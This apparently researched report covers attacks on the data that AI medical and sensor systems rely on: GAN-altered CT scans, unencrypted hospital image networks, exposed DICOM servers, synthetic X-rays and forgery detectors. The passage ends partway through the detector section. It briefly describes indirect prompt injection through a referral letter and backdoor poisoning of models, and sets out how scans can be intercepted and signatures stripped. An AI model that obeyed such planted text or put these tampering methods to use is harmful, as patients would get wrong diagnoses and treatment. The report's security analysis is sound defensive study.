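# Tampering with the data that AI decision systems rely on: medical scans, satellite images and sensor feeds

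## How altered data reaches an AI system

Input tampering means deliberately changing the data a system receives without changing the model. An AI system that looks for tumours in chest scans processes a file, so anyone who can change the file can change the result, often without knowing how the model works or where it runs. The same is true of the data used by a car that measures distance with lasers, a ship that takes its position from satellites, and a program that reads documents on someone's behalf.

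Computer security specialists have dealt with forged records for decades. But software can now generate convincing images cheaply, and more of the systems that receive the data are agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves, using tools or machinery, rather than only advising a person. When an agent is in charge, there may be nobody to look at a scan and notice that it seems odd.

The published cases include laboratory demonstrations, field tests on working equipment and real incidents. A laboratory result shows that a change is possible under the conditions the researchers arranged, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the laboratory has had the access or the motive to try.

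### One chest scan, from patient to treatment

For example, a doctor orders a CT (computed tomography) scan for a patient with a persistent cough. The scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs them into a stack of cross-sections. The hospital network carries these images to an archive, and an AI model marks suspicious spots. A radiologist reads the marked images, and a treatment team decides whether to operate, irradiate or wait. This chain of scene, sensor, transmission, storage, model and action is the decision pipeline. Data can change at any of the first four stages, or in the text that travels with the image.

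The scene is whatever the sensor points at, here the patient on the table. Another person could change it without any computer skill by lying down under the patient's name, and every later step would then work correctly on the wrong body. Researchers have altered scenes for cameras in subtler ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

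A sensor turns physical energy into numbers. An attacker who reaches the sensor can spoof it by feeding in a false signal that it accepts as real, or jam it by drowning out the true signal so that it receives nothing usable. A CT scanner sits in a shielded room and measures its own X-rays, so neither attack is likely to affect the chest scan. Satellite-navigation receivers and laser sensors work in the open and are far more exposed.

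A computer reconstructs the images in a medical scan from the detectors' raw measurements. Software then packs them into DICOM, the international standard format for sending, storing and displaying medical images, and the network carries the files to the archive. In 2019 researchers showed that they could add or remove signs of cancer in CT scans on their way to the radiologist. Commenting on that experiment, the security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted that medical device makers had thought about data integrity and authentication at all (Schneier (2019), *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*).

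One reader objected under the post that DICOM had offered digital signatures since about 2004. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who issued data and fails to verify if the data changes. But the reader granted that a hospital has to supply the system of keys and certificates itself, and left open whether vendors had built the feature in. The presence of signatures in the standard therefore does not mean that hospitals use them. DICOM's signatures also do not protect data between the detectors and the creation of the DICOM file, which requires technology from outside medicine. This is one commenter's account, not a survey of hospitals.

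Archives keep scans for years, which gives an attacker time to alter them. Radiologists judge a spot partly by comparing it with older images, so erasing an old scar from last year's scan could make the scar look like new growth in a current one. An attacker may change part of an authentic image (a local edit) or generate the whole image with software and pass it off as a recording (full synthesis).

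An attacker can also alter the text that accompanies a scan, which includes the patient's name, the date, the referral letter and earlier reports. Swapping two patients' names leaves the images unchanged but sends both patients towards the wrong treatment. If the system receiving the scan is a language model, an attacker can plant a sentence in the referral letter that the model follows as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

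What happens after the model produces its output matters as much as where the data was altered. The reader who defended DICOM also pointed out that a patient due for radiation therapy has a second scan on a different machine before treatment, which would probably reveal a planted tumour. A patient whose real tumour had been erased would still have symptoms, and doctors would probably order more tests, though perhaps after a harmful delay. Both are cross-checks, which compare an input with independent evidence of the same fact. They exist because treatment is slow and involves several people, not because hospitals designed them to catch forgeries. A pipeline that acts directly on the model's output would lack them unless its designers added them.

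### Tampering with the model instead

Attackers can also target the model itself. In data poisoning, they insert or modify examples in the training data, and in model poisoning, they alter the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues place both in the training stage, before the hospital has scanned the patient. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a working model and infers details of its design or parameters from the answers.

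A hospital that suspects poisoning can examine its training data, retrain the model, or replace it. None of that helps with an altered scan, because the model may be working correctly. If someone has added a tumour to the image, even a better model will report it.

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns to respond to a particular pattern, and later puts that pattern into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the finished model receives. An altered input can therefore be the second stage of an attack that began during training, and an investigator who finds one cannot rule out tampering with the model without examining it.

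### Where the NIST taxonomy fits badly

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a public draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and adds a separate index of them. The 2025 categories are the common vocabulary until the new edition is final.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The system types are predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The attacker's goals are to disrupt the system's availability, violate its integrity (make it produce the output the attacker wants), compromise privacy and, for generative systems, get around restrictions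 on use. Most input tampering fits this scheme as an integrity violation that happens after training, when the system is in use.

The definition of an evasion attack does not cover a tumour planted in a chest scan, although evasion looks like the closest class of attack. In an evasion attack, the adversary modifies an input so that the model assigns it to the wrong class, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues add that people still recognise the image as what it was. A planted tumour is close to the reverse. The radiologist sees the tumour too, and the model classifies the altered scan correctly, but the scan misrepresents the patient.

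The paper applies the term "evasion" more loosely to real incidents. Its examples include people who wore masks or wigs, or submitted deepfakes, to get past face recognition. Many of those inputs would also mislead a human clerk. Used this way, the term covers nearly any deceptive input, including the altered scan, so classifying an attack as evasion no longer helps in choosing a defence. Training a model to withstand tiny perturbations is a reasonable defence against them, but it doesn't help against disguises such as wigs.

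The same attack can also be classified differently depending on the type of system. For predictive AI, the power to modify what a deployed model receives is called "testing data control". For generative AI, the power to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running is called "resource control". Suppose someone alters a scan in the archive. The attacker has testing data control if a tumour classifier reads the scan, but resource control if a general-purpose assistant fetches it together with the patient's letters, even though the act, the access and the harm to the patient are the same.

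Jamming, which deprives a sensor of its signal, is even harder to classify. It resembles an attack on availability, but Vassilev and colleagues list only poisoning and overloading the model with queries as ways to cause an availability breakdown in predictive AI.

Part of the mismatch is deliberate. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks that look more like traditional hacking to computer security taxonomies. Breaking into a hospital network to edit a file falls mostly in the second group. The taxonomy also leaves out how an organisation should decide what to do about these attacks, which is a large part of what a hospital or the designer of an agent would want to know.

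### Five questions about an attacker

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. For input tampering, it helps to break this into five questions that apply equally to a scan, a radio signal and an email. The NIST scheme has no separate dimension for two of them, cost and who is deceived.

1. What access did the attacker have? The answer names a place in the pipeline, and says whether the attacker had to break in or could stand outside. Access that the researchers simply granted themselves for an experiment counts as an assumption.
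2. What did the attacker know? Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, with little or none, and gray-box attacks in between. In input tampering, knowledge of the surroundings can matter more: which archive the hospital uses, or which single sensor settles a question.
3. What was the goal? An attacker can add something that is not there, remove something that is, replace the whole input, or command the system through text it reads.
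4. What did it cost? Money is part of this, and so are time, skill and the risk of getting caught.
5. Whom did the change deceive: the machine, a person, or both? If only the machine goes wrong, a human reviewer is a real safeguard. If both do, adding reviewers who look at the same image achieves little.

These questions can be applied to real incidents in the 2025 taxonomy, including attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Access was easy because the service asks every applicant for a picture. The account doesn't suggest that the applicants knew how the model worked. They aimed to fool the machine by replacing one face with another, which could cost as little as the price of a mask. The figure doesn't show how many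 attempts succeeded, but at least one person got through. US prosecutors described a New Jersey man who used wigs and fake driving licences in a fraud scheme worth $2.5 million.

Attackers use simple methods elsewhere too. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The sample is biased because it excludes any more sophisticated pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless. Even so, the study is a reason to consider early on how much effort an attack requires, since an elaborate laboratory attack may be the wrong thing to worry about if a crude one achieves the same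 goal.

### Unaltered, authentic and true

People often ask whether an image is "real", which can mean three separate things: the data has not been altered since capture, it comes from its claimed source, or it correctly represents the state of the world that somebody is about to act on.

A sensor reading can be unaltered and come from an authentic source but still be wrong. Suppose a weather service runs a genuine thermometer that signs each reading and sends it to a database, and someone warms the air around it. The database holds exactly what the thermometer recorded, and the signature verifies, but the reading is wrong about the weather. People suspected that this had happened to a Paris weather sensor whose readings were used to settle bets.

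A scan can fail a check of its signature or origin and still be accurate. If a technician crops a scan to fit a slide, a signature over the original file will no longer verify, but the tumour it shows is still real. A copy that arrives without any record of its origin may also be complete and correct. Passing these checks does not prove that a scan is accurate either.

Each kind of defence addresses only part of the problem. Forensic detection judges from the data alone whether someone altered it. Provenance is a checkable record of where the data came from and what anyone did to it, and digital signatures are one way to make that record hard to forge. Checking whether the data is true requires comparing it with a second measurement, such as a reading from another thermometer some distance away or a scan from another machine.

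A test's value also depends on which part of the pipeline it covers. A signature protects data only after signing. If a hospital signs scans when they enter the archive, a scan that someone altered on the way there still receives a valid signature and appears authentic. Spoofing causes the same problem one step earlier, because a spoofed navigation receiver keeps an authentic, unaltered log of a false signal.

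### How to measure a detector

Three quantities describe how useful a detector of tampering is.

Sensitivity ("true positive rate" in the NIST glossary) is the share of tampered inputs that a detector flags. It is measured on the particular alterations in a test, so it may be high for one editing method and lower for another. Attackers can also adapt. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed ten methods for detecting inputs crafted to mislead a model.

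The false positive rate is the share of authentic inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Each false alarm causes a problem, such as a repeated scan or a delayed operation, and staff who see many of them may stop taking alarms seriously. Making a detector stricter usually raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate, so neither number is informative without the other.

The base rate is the share of a system's inputs that have been tampered with. It depends on the setting, not the detector, and nobody has a good estimate of it for hospital scans. Researchers often test detectors on sets in which a large share of the images are fake, but altered scans are presumably very rare in a working archive. When altered scans are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false.

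## CT scans altered between the scanner and the radiologist

The experiment that Schneier commented on came from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained software to add lung cancer to real CT scans or remove it. They then had three radiologists and an AI screening model diagnose the altered scans, in a test that did not affect any patient's treatment.

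The software is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generated images gradually become more convincing. The trained network filled in a small region of a real lung scan to match the surrounding anatomy, while the rest of the scan still showed the patient's own body. One version added tumours and another removed them. Both worked automatically, without manual retouching.

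### The two reading trials

The scans came from a public collection in which radiologists had already marked the nodules, small round growths that are sometimes cancerous, so the researchers knew what each scan showed before they changed it. The three radiologists who read the scans for the study had two, five and seven years of experience. The screening model had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

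In the first trial, each radiologist diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing the purpose of the study or that anyone had altered the images. Thirty came from patients without cancer, and the software had added one to four tumours to each. Another 30 came from patients with large nodules, and the software had removed all of these nodules. The remaining 20 were unaltered, half with cancer and half without.

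The three radiologists and the model also read untouched scans as a check on their accuracy. All of them cleared the ten healthy patients. The model and two of the radiologists found all ten real cancers, and the third radiologist found nine, so a lack of skill can't explain their results on the altered scans.

For the second trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 scans, five of each kind. The radiologists now had to identify real nodules, fake nodules and places where the software had removed one, and rate their confidence in each decision. Each scan took them about ten minutes on average.

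### Results before the warning

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and declared 94% of the patients with removed tumours healthy. The 99% reflects one miss in 90 readings, which Mirsky and colleagues attribute to human error, because the radiologist overlooked the fake tumour rather than recognising it as fake.

When the researchers asked afterwards, only the radiologist with five years' experience mentioned anything unusual, which was some noise in the area where one cancer had been removed from a scan. The radiologists agreed that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The fake tumours seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists.

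The published paper contains two sets of figures. Its introduction gives 99% and 94% for the first trial and 60% and 87% for the second, averaged across the three radiologists. Its results section gives 99.2% and 95.8%, then 70% and 90%, because it adds the model as a fourth reader, which the alterations fooled every time. The introduction's figures are the right ones for judging people. Those in the results section make the warning look less useful than it was, because they include a model that could not be warned.

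The figures for removals are also inconsistent. In the paper's patient-by-patient counts, the three radiologists missed the cancer in 28, 27 and 26 of 30 scans, an average of 90%, not 94%. The model still found cancer in four of the 30 scans in the same counts, so the paper's claim that the attack fooled it completely is true only of the added tumours.

| Share of altered scans that misled the reader | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
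|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% in the text, 90% by the counts |
| Screening model | 100% | 100% in the text, 87% by the counts |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |

### Results after the warning

The warning helped the radiologists spot added tumours but made little difference with removed ones. They still accepted 60% of the added tumours as real and missed 87% of the removals. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, so these percentages represent 9 and 13 readings out of 15, and two or three different answers would have changed either figure by 13 to 20 percentage points.

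One radiologist noticed a pattern that gave away several of the fake tumours. Mirsky and colleagues take this as a sign that teaching radiologists about the attack could stop some of it. Removals are probably harder to teach radiologists to spot, because they leave healthy-looking tissue that could be anywhere in the lungs, rather than a visible tumour to examine. Two of the three radiologists did not correctly identify any removals, and the third identified two.

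Suspicion also led the radiologists to raise a significant number of false alarms on tissue that nobody had touched. Their overall accuracy was 61% for added cancers and 39% for removals, and they had little confidence in their decisions. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that a radiologist who expects to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion.

The researchers also measured false alarms in a small side test. They made ten crude fakes by automatically pasting real tumours into healthy scans, mixed them with ten scans of real cancer, and gave all 20 to the radiologist who had noticed the pattern. The radiologist caught every fake but also called three of the ten real cancers fake. This is a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 30%, though measured on very few scans. At that rate, three in ten patients with real cancer would have their diagnosis questioned in a clinic.

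### How far the results carry

Three readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would do, and none of the three had more than seven years' experience. The study also tested only one disease. According to *Hospital viruses*, Ben-Gurion University's repost of Kim Zetter's 2019 Washington Post article, Mirsky expected the attack to work equally well for brain tumours, blood clots, fractures and arthritis. The paper includes pictures of brain tumours the software added to MRI scans, but the researchers did not ask radiologists to diagnose those scans.

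Results for mammograms are mixed. In an abstract from the 2018 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), radiologists trying to tell real mammograms from ones altered by a similar network scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?* describes a study from University Hospital Zürich in which radiologists could not spot the changes in low-resolution images but easily spotted them at higher resolution. The two accounts may describe overlapping work, so they should not count as independent evidence. They do show that fooling radiologists depends on the quality of the forgery. The Ben-Gurion software altered scans at full resolution.

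The scans in the trials came from the same public collection that the software was trained on. Images from a particular hospital's scanner may have a different texture, and the trials do not show how well the fakes would blend into them.

The 2017 screening model is now very old, and a current one would presumably read untouched scans better. A better model would still report added tumours, but it might detect cancer in more of the scans from which tumours were removed. The 2017 model still flagged four of those scans, which suggests that evidence of disease sometimes survives removal. Another defence is a tool trained to detect tampering instead of cancer, and researchers have since tested several on AI-generated X-rays.

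Three quarters of the scans were altered in the first trial and half in the second. Half of the first 80 scans also appeared to show cancer, far more than a radiologist would see in a screening programme, and radiologists who keep seeing tumours may become more likely to diagnose one. Even after the radiologists were warned about the fakes, they missed most of them. A radiologist in a hospital would have much less reason to look for altered scans, and there would presumably be far fewer to find.

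Finally, the trials ended at diagnosis. Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the Washington Post that several steps come between a suspicious scan and surgery or chemotherapy. He added that the patient would still suffer the distress of a cancer diagnosis and could face insurance problems. Those steps offer less protection to a patient whose tumour has been erased from the scan, because doctors have less reason to start them after a clean result.

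### The network that carries the scan

A hospital keeps its scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. The workstation beside the scanner sends each finished scan to a central server, which stores it and sends it to radiologists on request. Doctors in other departments can usually reach the same server, and some hospitals connect it to the web so that radiologists can work remotely. The scan therefore needs protection both as it moves between machines and in storage.

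With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues used a medical dummy as the patient to test whether an intruder could access scans on a working radiology network. They were able to intercept the images because the network sent them unencrypted.

Encryption in transit would have prevented this. The usual method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web traffic. Two machines verify each other's identity with certificates, agree on secret keys, and encrypt everything they send, attaching a check value to each piece of data. An intruder between them sees only scrambled data, and if the intruder changes any of it, the check fails and the receiving machine rejects it. The DICOM image standard has supported TLS since 1999, according to the *Security* page of the body that maintains it.

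TLS protects the scan only while it travels over the network. After the server decrypts and stores it, an intruder on that server or on the radiologist's computer could still alter it. A digital signature can reveal such changes because it stays with the file. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the image data, signs it with a private key, and stores the signature in the file with a certificate that identifies the signer. When a radiologist opens the scan, the viewing software recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signed one.

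If a single pixel has changed, the fingerprints differ. A scan with a tumour added or removed would fail this test, however realistic it looked, because the software compares numbers, not anatomy. The test also works when altered scans are very rare, because an intact scan passes however strange the patient's lungs look. False alarms would come from harmless changes to the file or from badly managed certificates.

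A 2020 review, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, dates signatures in the DICOM standard to 2001, somewhat earlier than the reader of Schneier's post remembered. DICOM (2022) requires software that claims to support its basic signature profile to guard stored images against unauthorised tampering and to validate signatures wherever possible. The second requirement is essential because a signature gives no protection unless a viewer checks it.

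*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* points out that where a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can remove the signature from an altered scan, which then looks like any other unsigned file. Signing protects scans only if the hospital treats a missing signature as suspicious, which is hard while many of its scanners cannot sign.

Signatures also lose their value, typically after a few years, because certificates expire and attacks on the cryptography improve. Re-signing a large archive is impractical. An outside service can instead create a certified timestamp by adding the date to the image's fingerprint and signing both, although the timestamp may also need renewing a few years later.

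Digital watermarks are harder to remove because they are faint signals hidden in the picture itself. Fragile watermarks break if anyone changes the image. But watermarks also degrade the image slightly, which doctors will rarely accept, and according to the review, AI models trained on both marked and unmarked scans could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. Watermarks have no common standard, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used them.

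### Why hospitals did not use these protections

TLS had been part of the standard for twenty years when Mirsky and colleagues tested the hospital. The company that supplied the hospital's PACS, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, confirmed to them that its customers did not turn encryption on because it was "not common practice". Some suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen a PACS that used them.

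Hospitals left encryption off partly because of old equipment. A new server that encrypts everything can't exchange data with an old scanner that doesn't support encryption. Suzanne Schwartz of the US Food and Drug Administration told the Washington Post that many hospitals lacked the money for more secure equipment or ran on infrastructure that was 20 years old.

Hospitals also trusted their internal networks. Mirsky said they were very careful about privacy when they shared data with other hospitals, but fairly lenient about what happened inside their own systems. Fotios Chantzis, a security engineer at the Mayo Clinic who took no part in the study, said many still assumed outsiders could not reach the internal network, which he considered long out of date. One Israeli hospital network that the researchers examined had tried to encrypt its traffic, but a configuration mistake left the images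 readable.

Signatures were also hard to adopt because both the device that creates the image and the device that displays it have to support them. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures while most of their other devices could not use them, and manufacturers had little reason to add a feature that few customers requested. One group of researchers had proposed placing a small computer after an old scanner to sign its images.

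Someone also has to give every machine that signs scans or checks signatures its own certificate and private key, along with a list of certificates to trust, and replace the certificates before they expire. In 2020 there was no widely accepted standard for automating this in a PACS.

DICOM, the standard for medical images, supports encryption but does not require it, leaving the decision to hospitals and manufacturers. The 2026 edition takes the same approach to security policy in general, providing mechanisms and letting others decide whether to use them (DICOM, 2026).

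### Exposed image servers in 2025 and 2026

None of the sources consulted gives the number of hospitals that encrypted or signed scans on their internal networks in 2025 or 2026. The recent evidence comes from searches for image servers that anyone on the internet can reach.

Huq and Alves counted 3,627 such servers in more than 100 countries in November and December 2025 for *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, an analysis for the security company TrendAI. Only five, or 0.14%, used the network port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Servers can also encrypt on other ports, so the share using encryption may be a little higher. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems in the United Kingdom that answered image requests from the public internet.

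Such counts can easily be too high, because security researchers set up decoy servers that imitate real ones. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026, found 6,646 apparent image servers and discarded 2,625 as decoys or other false hits. Of the remaining 4,021, 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without encryption and without checking who was connecting, and 1,551 of those ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

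The researchers deliberately did not try to read or change any patient's record, so they did not confirm that a stranger could have replaced images on these servers, though that is a reasonable inference. It is also unclear how many of the servers belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics, partly because ownership is hard to trace. But they cite an earlier survey that found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 exposed servers, so evidently many of these machines hold real patients' data.

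There is little evidence that the situation is improving. The earlier survey, from 2023, found a total close to those of the two recent surveys, although all three used different methods. When Yaben and colleagues scanned again in April, about half of the servers had become unreachable, apparently more because installations were temporary or addresses had changed than because anyone had fixed the servers. They then notified the people responsible and scanned once more in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes made a server meaningfully safer, and some of those might have happened even without the notifications.

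Product defaults partly explain why scans can be altered before they reach the radiologist. The researchers installed six products from five vendors, and none required a login for image connections or encrypted the images. The DICOM server in most of them started unencrypted by default. Many of the vendors they contacted were sceptical or blamed their customers for misconfiguring the software.

These findings, including the 0.14% figure, do not show how well hospitals in general protect scans internally, because a server that accepts connections from strangers on the internet is poorly secured by definition. The software's default settings are more informative, since a hospital that installs the same software behind a firewall also starts with unencrypted connections.

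### Whether anyone has altered a patient's scan

None of the sources consulted documents a malicious alteration of a real patient's scan. Huq and Alves mention altered images only as a possible consequence of exposed servers. The recorded attacks are mainly theft and ransomware. In 2024, for example, ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare in the United States forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and go back to paper charts.

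Yaben and colleagues also ran two decoy image servers for 324 days, from June 2025 to April 2026, and filled them with 50 invented patient records. They identified 15 attempts to collect the complete patient list. Twelve came from an academic institution that describes its scanning as harmless, and the other three came from two other sources. The researchers report no attempt to alter an image. But the decoys imitated only part of the protocol, and a public search engine had labelled both as decoys, so a capable attacker might well have stayed away. An attacker already inside a hospital would have had no reason to visit them.

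The lack of known cases is weak evidence that rare, targeted alterations don't happen. A hospital that does not sign its scans has no easy way to tell if one has been changed, and the radiologists in the Ben-Gurion trials noticed almost nothing until the researchers told them what to look for. The lack of cases is better evidence against frequent tampering, at least with added tumours, because biopsies would keep finding healthy tissue where the scans showed large tumours, and someone would probably look into the discrepancy eventually.

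Criminals who break into a hospital network can also make money by stealing or locking its data, whatever the scans show. Insurance fraud may be the most plausible motive for altering a scan. Mirsky and colleagues describe a person who alters their own scan to support an injury claim. That patient wants the false diagnosis and has a strong reason to avoid the further tests that would expose it.

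## AI-generated X-rays and the tools built to detect them

General-purpose image generators can produce an X-ray of a broken hand from a written description, so someone who wants to support a false injury claim no longer has to alter a real scan. Mickael Tordjman, of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, and his colleagues tested how well radiologists recognise such images and published the results in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026.

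### What the radiologists noticed

Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres took part, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. They worked in the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, and had up to 40 years of experience. They saw 264 X-rays, half authentic and half synthetic, divided into two sets. One set covered several parts of the body, and its fakes came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available through ChatGPT. The other contained only chest X-rays, and its fakes came from RoentGen, an open-source chest X-ray generator that Stanford researchers developed. The GPT-4o set had 154 images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, so the RoentGen set had 110.

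The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set without knowing the real purpose of the study. The researchers then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, which was itself a hint that a radiologist in a busy hospital would not get. Seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. Most news reports quoted that percentage, which is a share of the radiologists, not of the fake images detected.

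Once the researchers had told them about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the images into real and synthetic. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that their mean accuracy was 74.8% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set. Accuracy is the share of all images, including authentic ones, labelled correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. Individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92% on the ChatGPT set and between 62% and 78% on the RoentGen set.

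Tordjman also said that one in five synthetic X-rays went undetected. If that holds for the ChatGPT set, the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy of 75% implies that they called about 30% of the authentic X-rays fake. This estimate relies on rounded figures, but it suggests that much of their success in catching fakes came from being suspicious of all the X-rays.

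The radiologists were much better at diagnosis. JUCM reports that they were about 92% accurate on real and synthetic images alike. A synthetic X-ray has no patient, so a "correct" diagnosis presumably means the condition that the researchers had asked the generator to show. The fakes evidently showed those conditions clearly, and radiologists train to interpret images, not to question their origin. A diagnostic AI model would probably also diagnose a fake as if it were real. Good diagnostic performance therefore doesn't show that a hospital's staff or software would notice a forgery.

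Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a difference to how well radiologists detected AI-generated X-rays. Radiologists who specialise in muscles and bones did significantly better than other specialists, perhaps because several of the visible flaws were in the bones.

The flaws mostly made the images look too perfect. Tordjman listed overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, overly symmetrical lungs, very uniform blood vessels, and clean fractures that often crossed only one side of the bone. Hall reports that the radiologists named smooth bones with an evenly thick outer layer in 47% of cases, uniform grain in 35% and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30%. It is unclear whether "cases" means images or radiologists, though 47% and 35% would match eight and six of the 17 radiologists. Murphy, in *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*, adds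 that the researchers doubted whether knowing these signs would be enough and thought that updates to the generators might remove them.

### AI models as judges, and newer fakes

Tordjman and his colleagues gave the same task to four general-purpose AI models. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o labelled 85.1% of the images correctly, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed by four images, and the two lowest scores were not far above guessing. On the RoentGen set, the models ranged from 52% to 89%, with GPT-4o scoring 75.5%. GPT-4o had generated the fakes in the ChatGPT set, which may have made them easier for it to recognise, although it still missed some. The researchers acknowledged this overlap as a limitation.

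These models date from 2024 and 2025. A later test, *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), used 30 real chest X-rays and 30 from RoentGen, after a radiologist had removed the obviously unrealistic fakes. GPT 5.2 Thinking scored 71.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 66.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking 65.0%. Three other models scored between 50% and 58%, while 16 radiologists averaged 80.1%. With only 60 images, the three best models were within four correct answers of each other. There is no sign that the newer models had overtaken GPT-4o, which scored 75.5% on RoentGen images, though the two studies used different X-rays. Gemini 3 Pro misclassified a third of the images but rated its confidence at 3.8 out of 4 on average. All of these models have newer successors, which may do better.

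Wong and colleagues also tracked the radiologists' eyes. Their pupils were larger on average when they looked at real X-rays, even in an earlier session when they did not know that any were fake. The researchers interpret this as an unconscious sign that an image seems authentic. But pupils shrink when an image is brighter, so a difference in brightness between the real and synthetic X-rays could produce the same result.

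Image generators have improved too. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested two newer ones, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, each showing one of four diseases. They knew the set contained fakes, but not how many. They flagged 45.0% of the fakes and 7.6% of the real X-rays as fake.

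The radiologists' sensitivity was 45%, compared with about 80% in Tordjman's study, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. The average of their accuracy on real images and their accuracy on fakes was 68.7%, only about six points below the 74.8% on the ChatGPT set. Much of the difference in sensitivity may therefore reflect how readily each group called an image fake. The radiologists also often disagreed about which images were synthetic.

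The method of generation mattered more. The radiologists flagged 56.1% of the fakes made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a text description and a real, healthy X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. The real X-ray supplied believable anatomy and texture, and the generator added the disease. Wang and colleagues later showed each radiologist the fakes of this second kind that he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hospitals, however, rarely have a matching real image to compare.

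### Whole fakes and local edits

A wholly synthetic X-ray is well suited to fraud because the person making the claim chooses what the insurer or court sees and doesn't have to break into a hospital. Tordjman mentioned insurance claims, lawsuits over invented fractures, and Munchausen syndrome, in which people feign illness. Wang and colleagues describe how someone could alter their own healthy X-ray to show a disease, which would keep some of their real anatomy in the picture. They did not investigate whether anyone had done this, and none of the studies in this section documents a real case.

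A synthetic X-ray is less suitable for changing a particular patient's treatment. If an intruder put one into a hospital archive, the ribs, heart outline or old injuries might not match the patient's earlier images. A local edit avoids this problem by leaving most of the real scan unchanged, as the Ben-Gurion software did with CT scans.

A generator produces every part of a wholly synthetic image and may leave traces throughout it, while a local edit may affect only a few per cent of the image, so a detector that performs well on one kind of forgery may fail on the other. Many older collections of fake medical images contained only whole fakes or the output of one or two generators.

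### How automatic detectors work

Developers usually train a detector, which is a neural network, on a large collection of images labeled real or fake. Training adjusts the network until it can separate the two groups. It can use differences that no radiologist would see, such as slight regularities in the noise. Four recent projects, each with its own detector, show how the approach works and where it fails.

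In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) assembled MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slide, MRI, CT and X-ray images. Half are real, and half are entirely synthetic, made by 12 generators. Their detector builds on CLIP, a model already trained to match ordinary pictures with captions. CLIP mainly represents what a picture shows, so the researchers added one set of filters that looks for flaws at several sizes and another that suppresses the visible content and examines how neighbouring pixels relate. The detector also compares each new image with a small bank of labelled real and fake examples.

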